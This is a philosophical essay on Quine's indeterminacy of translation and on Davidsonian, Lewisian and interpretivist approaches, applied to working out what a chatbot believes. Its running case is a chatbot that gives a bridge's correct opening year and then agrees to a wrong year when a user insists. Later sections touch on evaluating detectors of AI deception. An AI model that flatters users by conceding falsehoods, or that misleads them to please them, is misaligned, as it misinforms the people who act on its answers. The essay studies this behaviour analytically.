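- *f*(Southbridge) = 1934
- *f*(1932) = Southbridge
- *f*(1934) = Northbridge

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Proxy interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Northbridge" | Northbridge | The year 1932 |
| "Southbridge" | Southbridge | The year 1934 |
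| "1932" | The year 1932 | Southbridge |
| "1934" | The year 1934 | Northbridge |
| "is a bridge" | True of Northbridge and Southbridge | True of 1932 and 1934 |
| "opened in" | Relates Northbridge to 1932, and Southbridge to 1934 | Relates 1932 to Southbridge, and 1934 to Northbridge |

On the proxy interpretation, "opened in" relates a year to a bridge that did not open in that year. "Northbridge opened in 1932" now means that 1932 is a year in which Southbridge did not open, which is true. "Northbridge opened in 1934" now means that 1932 is a year in which Northbridge did not open, which is false, as the original was. "Some bridge opened in 1934" was true because Southbridge opened that year. It is still true, because "bridge" now applies to the years 1932 and 1934, and 1934 is a year in which Northbridge did not open.

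The same holds for every sentence in this small language. Suppose the name *a* stands for an object *o*. On the proxy interpretation, "*a* is F" is true if *f*(*o*) is one of the proxies of the F things. Since no two objects share a proxy, the sentence is true exactly when *o* is one of the F things, as on the original interpretation. The same reasoning works for relations. Adding "not", "and" or "or" preserves the match in truth values, because these words depend only on the truth values of the parts. "Some" and "every" preserve it too, because each object in the domain is the proxy of exactly one object. Even "is the same as" can keep its usual meaning, since two proxies are identical only if the originals are.

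Quine reinterprets a cat's name, "Tabitha", to stand for the whole cosmos minus the cat. If the other words are reinterpreted to match, every sentence keeps its truth value and its ties to sensory stimulation. He called this the inscrutability of reference, and later thought "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name.

Unlike replacing plus with quus, applying a proxy function never changes which answers are correct. If a chatbot writes "Northbridge opened in 1934", the sentence is false on both interpretations in the table. An interpreter who only wants to sort true replies from false ones can therefore ignore the problem that proxy functions raise.

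### The argument from physical theory

Proxy functions leave open what the words refer to, but the sentence as a whole can keep its translation. Quine also claimed that whole sentences could have conflicting translations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his case for this the argument from above. It starts with scientific theories:

1. Two physical theories can conflict with each other and still fit every possible observation.
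2. A linguist translating a foreign physicist can match his observation reports to her own, but his theoretical sentences have no such direct tie to observation. She could translate them so that he holds either theory.
3. Even after she has decided which theory is true, nothing determines which of them he holds.

For example, the same measurements could fit a curved space or a flat space in which some force distorts every ruler. If foreign surveyors report such measurements and have a theory about them, they could believe in curved space under one translation manual and in the force under another. Quine credits Levy with a plausible example based on measurement in unusual geometries, but he concedes that nobody could supply a real case because it would involve too much of a language.

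This argument has the stronger conclusion, because two translations of a sentence could even differ in truth value. But its support is weaker. Nobody has proved that rival theories of the whole physical world would fit all possible observations. Even if that were proved, the second step would need more, because the translations must also fit the physicist's dispositions to draw conclusions from his theoretical sentences and answer objections to them. Quine expected adjustments elsewhere in the manual to take care of this, but he did not prove that they would. The argument from proxy functions proves a more modest conclusion, which Quine called "trivial and indisputable".

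### Objections from Chomsky, Evans and causal theories

Chomsky's charge that translation is merely underdetermined, like physics, applies most directly to the argument from above. Quine already thought that sameness of meaning was worse off than truth in physics. A physicist always works within some theory, and by that theory there are facts about molecules. In a reply to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, Quine explained that calling molecules "posits" did not mean he doubted they were real. But on his view, settling all the physical facts would still not decide between the two translation manuals.

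Chomsky could reply that Quine has left out some facts, for instance that children may have an inborn tendency to take a new word as a name for a whole object. Quine knew that linguists assume something similar when they pair a short word with "rabbit" and a longer one with "rabbit part". He accepted this as a working rule, but warned against treating it as "a substantive law of speech behavior". Whether it is one looks like a question for research. Dolan (1967) similarly complained that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence relevant to judging a translation manual.

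Quine answered that linguists have to be behaviourists because everyone learns a language by observing what other people say and do. This shows what evidence learners have, but they may all go beyond it in the same way, and this may help fix what their words mean. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who does not share Quine's behaviourism. It is less help to an interpreter who has only behaviour to go on, because she can't observe the facts that might decide between her manuals.

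Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), raised a difficulty about how words combine. Suppose an interpreter takes "gavagai" to apply to undetached rabbit parts, and another word to mean "white". A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, so speakers should assent to "white gavagai" when they see it. If they dissent, the interpreter has to reinterpret "white" as something like "part of a white animal". She also has to change her account of counting, because speakers say there are two gavagais when they see two rabbits, which have far more than two parts.

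A defender of Quine can make all of these changes, but must then mention whole rabbits to say when each expression applies, even though "gavagai" supposedly does not refer to whole rabbits. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words, and the ordinary interpretation does this better. Quine would say that simplicity is a good reason to prefer a manual but does not make it the only true one. Evans and Quine disagree about whether a theory of meaning has to explain speakers' abilities or only match their sentences.

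Causation also gives us a good reason to reject the strangest proxies, because rabbits cause people to say "gavagai" and the cosmos minus a rabbit does not. It gives us less reason to reject rabbit parts and stages, since light from a rabbit also comes from a part of its surface during a stage of its life. Quine's defender can add that a proxy function reinterprets "causes" along with every other word, so "Rabbits cause us to say 'gavagai'" stays true on the deviant interpretation.

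A causal theorist can fairly reply that the causal relation itself connects words to things, whatever anyone means by the word "causes". If so, reference involves more than the pattern of true sentences. The theorist would still have to say which of a remark's many causes its words refer to.

### When the speaker is a chatbot

An English-speaking interpreter still chooses a translation manual when a chatbot writes in English, although she seems to avoid these difficulties by translating each of its sentences by the same sentence. Quine calls this homophonic translation, and people use it with each other all the time. He describes how to construct a perverse alternative by translating English into a foreign language with one manual and back with a rival one.

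The problem of reference therefore extends to the interpreter's own words. She can say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but then someone can ask what her word "rabbits" refers to. In his 1968 lectures on ontological relativity, Quine said that in practice we end this regress by acquiescing in our mother tongue, which means we stop translating our words and use them. We can then give the ordinary answer that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, although this doesn't refute the other manuals.

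An interpreter who takes a chatbot's words at face value extends this policy to the chatbot. The policy works well in practice, though a later section covers whether the chatbot's text inherits meaning from human speakers. The chatbot places 1934 after 1933, and if asked in 2026 how old a bridge from 1934 is, it says 92 years, so the interpreter has no practical reason to read its "1934" as the name of a bridge.

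However, someone interpreting a text-only chatbot lacks some of the evidence that Quine's linguist relied on. The chatbot cannot see a rabbit, so everything that prompts its assent is verbal. Quine discusses a similar complication, in which a villager may assent to the linguist's "Gavagai?" because a bystander has pointed at something in the grass and said the word. Every prompt to a text-only chatbot is like that bystander's remark.

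Suppose the chatbot agrees to any date that a user insists on. The user's insistence then belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of both "The bridge opened in 1934" and "The bridge opened in 1936". We would conclude that the chatbot's assent is a poor guide to what it accepts, as it would be with a villager who agreed with everything, not that the two sentences mean the same. Smooth conversation is weak evidence too, since a chatbot trained to please its users will converse smoothly whether or not it accepts what they say.

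The interpreter can also depart from a face-value reading to avoid a contradiction. Quine points out that when someone answers "Yes and no", we suppose he takes the question in two senses. Similarly, the chatbot that gave 1932 and then accepted 1934 might have used "opened" for the first trains in one reply and for the first cars in the other. But if the chatbot has never distinguished the two, it is simpler to suppose that the meaning of "opened" stayed the same and the answer changed.

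### Asserting, conceding and performing

Suppose the interpreter takes every word of the second reply at face value, so that "1934" means 1934. She still doesn't know what the chatbot was doing with the sentence. It might have been asserting that the bridge opened in 1934, conceding the point to end a dispute, or playing an agreeable character. A witness, a tired negotiator and an actor could all say "The bridge opened in 1934" with the same meaning, and a manual that pairs sentences with sentences would give all three the same translation.

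Translators conventionally assume that speakers affirm the sentences they volunteer. Quine discusses a manual by Massey that shows this assumption by dropping it. The manual translates each sentence as its opposite, so "The bridge opened in 1932" becomes "The bridge did not open in 1932", but it also treats speakers as *denying* the sentences they volunteer. Someone who denies that the bridge did not open in 1932 is committed to its having opened then, so the two reversals cancel out. Quine calls the second reversal "gratuitous" because it departs from the convention.

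That convention makes sense for a villager who sees a rabbit and says "Gavagai". It is less secure for a chatbot, which might be writing dialogue or giving in to a user. The interpreter could ask the chatbot whether it means what it wrote, but its "yes" could also be an assertion, a concession or part of a performance, just as "I mean it" can be a line in a play.

Some tests that work on people are also less useful here. If someone accepts 1934 in an argument but goes back to 1932 the next day, we suspect she was only humouring us. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory of past conversations will probably go back to 1932 in the next one, whatever it was doing when it accepted 1934.

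## Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

When a villager assents to "Gavagai?" as a rabbit runs past, Quine's linguist takes him to mean that there is a rabbit and to believe that there is one. He could instead mean that there is a hare, and mistake every rabbit he sees for a hare. Or he could mean that an ancestor is passing, and believe that ancestors return as rabbits. His assent depends on both what the words mean and what he believes. If the linguist knew either, she could work out the other, but she starts with neither.

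This circle is the central problem of Davidson's radical interpretation. According to Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson took his solution from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. A gambler's choice of bet also depends on two unknowns, how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she wants it. If we hold one fixed, we can solve for the other. Davidson holds belief fixed by assuming that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter believes.

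### Davidson's procedure

Davidson supposes that an interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true, even before she knows what it means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates her next steps with the rabbit. If K is the villagers' language, they run:

1. A speaker of K holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, when he can see a rabbit.
2. After many such observations, she infers that speakers of K hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
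3. She concludes that "Gavagai!" is true, when a speaker of K says it, if and only if that speaker can see a rabbit.

The second step concerns what speakers accept, and the third concerns what is true. To get from the second to the third, the interpreter has to assume that people are usually right about the rabbits in front of them. Davidson calls this the principle of correspondence. The assumption is most plausible for things in plain view, since a speaker can more easily have a reasonable but false belief about something distant or past.

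The conclusion also has to fit into a theory of the whole language, and Davidson took the form of that theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German has axioms for words, such as that "Schnee" refers to snow, and rules for combining them. For every German sentence, it implies a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." To find such a structure in an unknown language, the interpreter looks for logical patterns among the sentences a speaker holds true. To do this, she must assume that he reasons by the laws of logic, an assumption Davidson calls the principle of coherence. Coherence and correspondence together make up his version of charity.

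Truth may seem too weak to capture meaning. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, but also if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory with the second result must connect "Schnee" with grass somewhere in its axioms, so it will give the wrong truth condition when a German points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee". He also wanted the theory's statements to hold as laws, and the one about grass does not, because "Schnee ist weiss" would still be true if all the grass turned brown.

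The interpreter cannot interpret the speaker as right about everything, because at some point that would make his behaviour look irrational, and she has to attribute an error to him. The encyclopedia therefore warns against describing charity as maximising agreement. The interpreter should attribute a false belief to the speaker when what she knows about his history makes that more reasonable than attributing a true one.

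Davidson accepted that several theories may still fit a speaker equally well. He compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperatures. The comparison is reassuring if the rival theories describe one underlying structure. It is harder to apply to the bridge example, because one interpreter may call the chatbot's second reply a lie and another a mistake, and these don't look like two scales for measuring the same thing.

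### Lewis and Karl

In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. We start with every physical fact about him, including his inner workings, his history and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. Lewis asks how, and how far, these facts determine the facts about Karl's mind and language, without suggesting that anyone could actually work them out this way. He proposes six constraints on an answer, all taken from common sense.

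| Constraint | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes to speech fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
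| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason to deceive |
| The triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis spelled out rationalization in terms of expected utility. Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, what he actually does should be the best bet, given his beliefs and desires. (Researchers who infer a system's goals have to make a similar assumption about its planner, the subject of a later section.)

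Lewis illustrates the truthfulness constraint by imagining that Karl sometimes calls out "Ionlay!" If the word means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, believe that his companions want the same, and believe there is a lion when he hears one of them say it. This constraint brings a norm into the interpretation from the start, because the interpreter looks for meanings that would make Karl and his companions truthful.

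The same constraint limits how she can interpret a chatbot that agrees with any date a user gives. She might try to count the chatbot as truthful by taking "The bridge opened in 1934" to mean "You insist on 1934". But its users take the sentence to be about a bridge, and act on it. Lewis's convention includes the listeners as well as the speaker, so her reading does not fit it.

Lewis thought that Davidson's approach gave too much weight to language as a vehicle for belief and too little to everything else people do. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of his behaviour, including speech, and only then use truthfulness to find out what Karl's sentences mean. This method has little to start from with a text-only chatbot, but more with one that also carries out tasks. For example, the chatbot might agree to 1934 in the conversation but put 1932 on a sign it is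 designing for the same user, which would suggest that it had only been humouring the user.

### Reading one's own opinions into the subject

An interpreter who assumes that other people share her beliefs may read those beliefs into what they say. Suppose she thinks that whales are fish, and a speaker applies the word "blick" to cod, herring and salmon, but never to whales. He means "fish" and knows that whales aren't fish. Because of her mistake, she will either conclude that he is wrong about whales or, to avoid attributing an error to him, decide that "blick" means "fish other than whales".

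Davidson and Lewis both knew that charity means judging a speaker's beliefs by the interpreter's own. Lewis says that Karl, the person being interpreted, ought to believe what we believe, "in our opinion". He imagines someone objecting that this is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Ellis notes that when Davidson compares what a speaker holds true with the objective truth, it helps to understand the objective truth as whatever the interpreter believes.

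Davidson defends charity mainly by arguing that an interpreter has no alternative to it. Two people can disagree about when a bridge opened only if they agree about a great deal else, such as what bridges are and how people number years. Without that background, the interpreter could not identify what they disagreed about. And if she found no consistency at all in someone's behaviour, she would have nothing to interpret. For Davidson, a person must be largely rational to have thoughts and speak a language, so an interpreter cannot choose whether to be charitable.

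This defence supports assuming that two people agree about a lot, but it doesn't show that they must agree about any particular thing. The interpreter who thinks whales are fish shares thousands of beliefs with the speaker about cod, water and boats. That is enough for them to talk, but she still misunderstands "blick".

Ellis argues that the defence itself depends on a prior assumption that minds are open to interpretation. Someone who thinks of beliefs as inner states could hold that a creature nobody can interpret still has them. Ellis finds little argument for the assumption in Davidson's work, and what he does find again relies on interpretation. He does not claim that the assumption is false. But even if it is true, Davidson's argument shows only what an interpreter must assume about a chatbot that has beliefs, and gives her no reason to think that the chatbot has any.

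### The principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed a different correction in 1973, the principle of humanity. It says that the interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that she would have had in the subject's circumstances. Suppose a tourist says that a bridge opened in 1934, a date misprinted in his only guidebook. An interpreter who asks what she would have believed with the same guidebook will conclude that he trusted it and is wrong. If she were determined to make him right, she might instead look for something else that happened in 1934, such as the opening of a footpath across the bridge.

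Lewis's fuller account of charity is very similar to the principle of humanity. He suggests that a single method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from the evidence of Karl, the person being interpreted, to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. A single set of basic values should also yield our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. Davidson's interpreter likewise imagines herself in the speaker's position. The principle of humanity therefore corrects the crudest form of charity more than it competes with charity in general.

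It also reduces the problem of projection without removing it. The interpreter no longer assumes that the subject shares her opinions, but she still assumes that he reasons from evidence as she does. If she trusts guidebooks too readily, for example, she will expect him to do the same.

### A place unlike any human one

An interpreter can imagine being in a villager's place because she would see the same rabbit with similar eyes. It is harder to say what a chatbot's place is. Suppose she imagines sitting in a windowless room where she can only exchange messages. A stranger asks when a bridge opened, she gives a date she half remembers, and he insists on another. She might well defer to him, since he may live next to the bridge. But if she imagines having read a hundred reference books that all give 1932, she will probably insist on that date.

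Which of these is closer to the chatbot's position depends on whether its training text counts as evidence it has or only as a cause of its behaviour. We make this distinction for people all the time. A historian's reading gives her evidence about bridges, whereas a strict upbringing might make her reluctant to contradict anyone. But training a language model on text about bridges and rewarding it for agreeing with people both adjust its weights, and we have no common-sense rule for separating evidence from mere causes here.

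Lewis recognised that training can change how people reason and what they value. For example, Karl may have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel. But common sense doesn't tell us exactly what effects training has, so Lewis set them aside and asked for only an approximate match between Karl and us. This is reasonable for people, who are fairly alike to begin with, but much less so for a chatbot, because before training its weights give it no views or habits to compare with ours.

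Crude charity avoids these difficulties, but only by ignoring the chatbot's situation. The interpreter believes that the bridge opened in 1932, so she attributes that belief to the chatbot and gets a definite answer. The principle of humanity takes the situation into account, so the answer depends on how she describes that situation.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the right interpretation of Karl depends on others of his kind. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17, and this holds for the defective one too, even though the state no longer has its usual effects there.

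Suppose that developers retrain a copy of a chatbot until it agrees with everything users say. In the original, a certain pattern of activations occurs when the chatbot sticks to the answer 1932. If the original and the copy belong to the same kind, that pattern may still count as a belief in 1932 in the copy, even though it no longer affects what the copy says. If the copy is a kind of its own, the pattern's role in the original is no reason to count it as a belief in the copy. Lewis accepted that it may be unclear which kind a subject belongs to, and that its beliefs would then be indeterminate to that extent.

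Robert Williams, who has developed Lewis's approach, writes in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021) that the familiar theories of rationality are designed for humans. To interpret an alien mind, we would need either an account of its psychological structure and of what is rational for it, or a theory of rationality that presupposes nothing about human minds. He says we have neither. Chalmers expects that even the categories of belief and desire may need refining before they explain AI systems well.

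### The bubble puzzle

An interpreter who is worried about projection might require only that the subject's beliefs are consistent, that he revises them properly when he gets new evidence, and that he does what his beliefs and desires recommend. These are requirements of structural rationality, which concerns how a subject's attitudes fit together. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, argues that they are far too weak. He calls the problem the bubble puzzle, and developed it from a sketch that Lewis published in 1984.

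Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in a normal world. Another possible explanation is that he thinks things are normal only inside a bubble a few hundred miles wide, with nothing but void beyond it, and wants to be rich in a world like that.

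The table gives invented figures for both explanations. Each cell shows Karl's credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that he is in that world and does that act, then the value he places on the outcome.

| World and act | Ordinary Karl | Bubble Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Normal world, hits the seesaw | 0.49, value 10 | 0.01, value 0 |
| Normal world, does nothing | 0.49, value 0 | 0.01, value 0 |
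| Bubble world, hits the seesaw | 0.01, value 0 | 0.49, value 10 |
| Bubble world, does nothing | 0.01, value 0 | 0.49, value 0 |

The expected value of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely each is if Karl does it. For ordinary Karl, hitting the seesaw has an expected value of (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.5 = 9.8. For bubble Karl it is (0.01 × 0 + 0.49 × 10) / 0.5, which is also 9.8. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0 for both, so both hit the seesaw.

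Everything Karl could see or do lies inside the bubble, where the two worlds are exactly alike, so no experience would make him favour one over the other. Williams proves more generally that if two sets of beliefs and desires agree about every combination of evidence and action, they lead to the same choices in every possible situation. So even all of Karl's dispositions together wouldn't show whether he believes in distant stars.

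Lewis's sketch swapped individual pairs of worlds. Williams shows that this can change which act is best according to causal decision theory. Lewis himself held this theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. Williams repairs the argument by swapping whole backgrounds, as the table does, so that all the normal worlds change places with all the bubble worlds.

Proxy functions leave the truth value of each of a speaker's sentences unchanged, but the bubble interpretation attributes wildly false beliefs about everything far away to an ordinary person.

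### Responding to good reasons

Williams's solution is to require substantive rationality as well. A substantively rational subject responds to good reasons for belief and action. Karl has no good reason to think the world ends a few hundred miles away, so the bubble interpretation makes him much less rational than the ordinary one, even though it is just as consistent.

Pautz gives a simpler example in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of Williams's 2020 book. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, and she jumps out of the way. We would say that she saw the rock coming and did not want it to hit her. But she might instead believe that the rock is flying away from her, want it to hit her, and think that jumping aside will magically turn it around. Both accounts make sense of her jump, but the second is absurd because she has no reason to believe such things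 or to want the pain.

Requiring true beliefs would also rule out the bubble, but it would rule out reasonable false beliefs too. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, discusses a world in which a demon knocks balls about with a tennis racquet, and the red ones that Sally sees always happen to turn upwards. She concludes that all red balls do this. She has reasoned well from misleading evidence, and an interpreter should not deny her the belief just because it is false.

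Substantive rationality is one of several possible solutions. Lewis proposed that natural properties make better contents for beliefs, just as they make better meanings for words. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which the subject is best disposed to know things. The puzzle shows that an interpretation must meet some standard beyond consistency, even if the interpreter knows everything the subject would do.

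Williams's standard consists of facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies and which actions a subject's beliefs and desires justify. He treats these facts as a new basic ingredient, additional to the physical facts. On this view, what Karl believes depends on which reasons are really good, whatever his interpreter thinks. Lewis's statement of charity blurs this point because it moves from what Karl ought to believe to what we think he ought to believe. In *Radical parochialism about reference*, Gamester and Williams draw a similar distinction between the argument that nothing settles what our words refer to and the argument that our scheme of reference is parochial.

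An interpreter who accepts Williams's view still has to use her own judgment to decide which reasons are good, so in practice she can't presuppose correct norms without presupposing some of her own. But it matters whether she thinks the correct norms or her own make her interpretation true. An interpreter who learns that she has trusted guidebooks too much can correct what she said about the tourist. If her own norms had made that interpretation true, there would have been no mistake to correct.

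This answer requires facts about good reasons that don't depend on who is judging. Williams assumes there are such facts and, as Pautz notes, does not try to explain them in physical terms. Philosophers writing about other cultures have long disagreed about whether standards of rationality vary between communities, and someone who thinks they do will say that Williams's answer is still parochial. His standards also cover only how a subject should form beliefs and choose actions. They do not include "say what is true" or "say what the user accepts", so an interpreter could know exactly which reasons are good and still not know which of these norms applies to a chatbot's reply.

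### Charity and the bridge

Davidson's procedure starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. It runs into trouble at this first step when a chatbot says "The bridge opened in 1934", because the interpreter doesn't know whether the chatbot holds the sentence true or is only saying it.

Lewis noticed this problem and suggested successive approximation. The interpreter first uses charity to make a provisional list of beliefs. She then leaves out anything the subject said when he would have had a reason to deceive, and revises the list. In the bridge example, she would start by supposing that the chatbot believes the answer is 1932, which is true and is what it said when nobody was pressing it. If it also wants to please users, it had a reason to hide this belief when the user insisted, so she leaves out the second reply. Charity applied in this order favours reading the second reply as a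 concession by a chatbot that still believed the answer was 1932.

But she reached this result by putting truth first. She could instead put more weight on coherence, meaning a fit between what the chatbot says and what it believes. She would then prefer to say that the chatbot was sincere both times, but changed its mind and ended up with a false belief.

A simple scoring rule makes the trade-off between truth and coherence explicit. An interpretation's score is *w* times the share of replies at which the chatbot's belief is true (truth), plus (1 − *w*) times the share in which it says what it believes (coherence).

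| Interpretation | True belief | Says what it believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It conceded | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | *w* + (1 − *w*)/2 = (1 + *w*)/2 |
| It changed its mind | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | *w*/2 + (1 − *w*) = 1 − *w*/2 |

The two scores are equal when *w* is one half. The concession scores higher when *w* is above that, and the change of mind scores higher when it is below. A thousand more conversations that went the same way would not change any of the shares, so they would not help her choose. Neither Davidson nor Lewis gives a value for *w*, and it is hard to see what would fix one.

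Lewis insisted that if two interpretations could both meet all the constraints perfectly, we must have overlooked a constraint. But he allowed that when no interpretation fits perfectly, there may be several equally good compromises, and then nothing makes one of them the true one. If the bridge example is such a case, there may be no fact about whether the second reply was a lie or a mistake. However, Lewis's interpreter could also examine the chatbot's weights and activations, which might support one reading over the other.

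Asking which interpretation makes the chatbot more responsive to reasons gives a less arbitrary result, but it still depends on disputed judgments. If the chatbot's training text counts as evidence, then it had strong evidence for 1932, and abandoning this belief because a stranger insisted would be poor reasoning. The concession reading avoids attributing that error but attributes a willingness to mislead a user to please him, and the interpreter has to decide whether this is a reasonable thing to want. Pautz points out that Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs.

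On the remaining interpretation, the chatbot was playing an agreeable character. It believed 1932 all along, and since a performer does not assert his lines, it never said anything it did not believe. This interpretation gets full marks under the scoring rule, whatever *w* is, and so would the same interpretation of a human clerk who gave in to a customer. We would reject it for the clerk, as we reject the bubble for Karl, because the clerk had no reason to think he was performing. The interpreter can't dismiss it so quickly for a chatbot, because developers do give chatbots characters to play, and their training text includes a lot of fiction. She first needs a view about what would give a chatbot a good reason to treat a plain question about a bridge as part of a performance.

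## Attributing beliefs from behaviour and from internal states

After applying charity, the interpreter still had three readings of the chatbot's second reply: it conceded the point, it changed its mind, or it was performing. Interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, so a good enough interpreter could not miss what the chatbot believes. On this view, if she knew everything relevant and still could not choose, no fact would make one reading the true one. This conflicts with the natural thought that one reading is true and she lacks the evidence to say which.

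Byrne's *Interpretivism* states the view as the claim that someone believes that p if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would attribute that belief to them. In the version Byrne attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, this interpreter uses the same methods as the rest of us but never misapplies them. She also knows everything that ordinary people would count as evidence, including details such as the reddening of someone's ears. She cannot start out knowing what the subject believes, because that would make the claim trivial.

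Under the formula, a real interpreter is wrong whenever the ideal interpreter would disagree with her, so belief is not a matter of opinion. But the formula does not explain belief in more basic terms, because the ideal interpreter also has beliefs.

### The intentional stance

Dennett argues that we predict a chess-playing computer by treating it as an opponent who wants to win. He calls this the intentional stance. In principle we could work from the computer's physical make-up or its design, but both are far too complicated to use during a game. Byrne reports that, for Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than being "a system whose behaviour is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy".

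DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the stance:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

The second and third steps need both a norm of rationality and a purpose to start from. Nobody disputes the purpose of a chess computer, but the bridge chatbot's purpose is less clear. If it is to inform people, the chatbot ought to want to tell the truth, and we need to explain why it accepted 1934. We should expect it to accept 1934 if its purpose is to keep users happy. The interpreter can't infer the purpose from the two replies, so she has to get it from another source, such as the developer.

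### Real patterns

Critics objected that the intentional stance makes beliefs too easy to attribute, because we can describe anything as wanting to do whatever it does. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description can have exceptions, as long as it is still shorter with the exceptions listed. We can predict a great deal about people from a few beliefs and desires, so on this test the pattern we describe by attributing them is real.

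Suppose a chatbot has a thousand disputes with users about dates and usually gives in. Listing the outcomes takes 1,000 bits, one for each dispute. We could instead state a rule and list its exceptions, each of which takes about 10 bits to pick out from the thousand disputes. The rule lengths below are invented.

| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every outcome | None | None | 1,000 bits |
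| "It accepts the user's date" | 100 bits | 30, at 10 bits each | 400 bits |
| "It accepts the user's date unless the user sounds unsure" | 200 bits | 20, at 10 bits each | 400 bits |

Both rules describe real patterns and compress the record equally well, but they make different predictions about the next user who sounds unsure. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, predict that person's behaviour about equally well, and be wrong in different cases. He thought no deeper fact would then show which interpreter was right.

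Compression counts against artificial rules like quus, since an arbitrary cut-off takes extra bits to state. The number of extra bits depends on the vocabulary, because a language with a single word for quus could state the rule briefly. But compression does not provide a norm. The first rule in the table has 30 exceptions, the disputes in which the chatbot kept to its own date. The rule fails to describe these cases, but that alone does not make them mistakes by the chatbot.

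### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), apply interpretivism to language models. They start from a rival view, on which a model is like a library or a photocopier: it has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and the words it produces can only inherit their meaning from people. They defend this account for most of what models write, including sentences nobody has written before, but think it has trouble with new names.

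They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no one in the training text had called him that. In their second case, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, which did not exist before the model drew them. Here they rely on earlier studies of what models can draw and describe.

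On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it. If models have intentions, the new names are easy to explain. Otherwise, we need a different theory of how names begin, or we have to deny that these names mean anything.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could instead belong to a person, such as someone who rates the model's answers, a developer, the user or the reader. They expect that models never trained on ratings could do the task too. Two teams of developers could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if its names had meaning for only one team. A random process could produce the prompt, so that no user intended anything. They find readers the most promising option, but relying on readers would count too many things as meaningful. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet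 weather, people could learn from it, but the frog would not have said anything about rain.

The example is better evidence that the chatbot intended to refer to someone than that it intended to refer to Robespierre. Most of the details also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. A person could tell us whom she had in mind, but if we ask the chatbot, its answer might not be a report of any choice it made earlier.

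Lederman and Mahowald then ask whether beliefs and desires explain models' behaviour well. They test whether the explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances, and lets people derive predictions easily. An apple's "desire to fall" fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has it. But if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We can predict this by supposing that the model believes what we told it, whereas nobody could work it out by hand from the weights.

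They conclude that interpretivists have some evidence that language models have beliefs, without claiming that the models are conscious. The three tests are less useful for choosing between particular beliefs. For example, "it conceded" and "it changed its mind" both predict the replies about the bridge and are both easy to use.

### Belief, goal and action

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, met the same difficulty when they looked for examples of AI deception to test a detector on. They explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so if we know two of them, we can often work out the third.

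They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog might be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. This test works because we already have a good idea of what the dog wants. With most animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses.

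There is no such list for language models. "Reduce the training loss" (the measure of error that training drives down) is a poor description of a model's goal, for the same reason that "maximise genetic fitness" is a poor description of what a dog wants. An interpreter may therefore have to work out both the model's beliefs and its goals from its behaviour alone.

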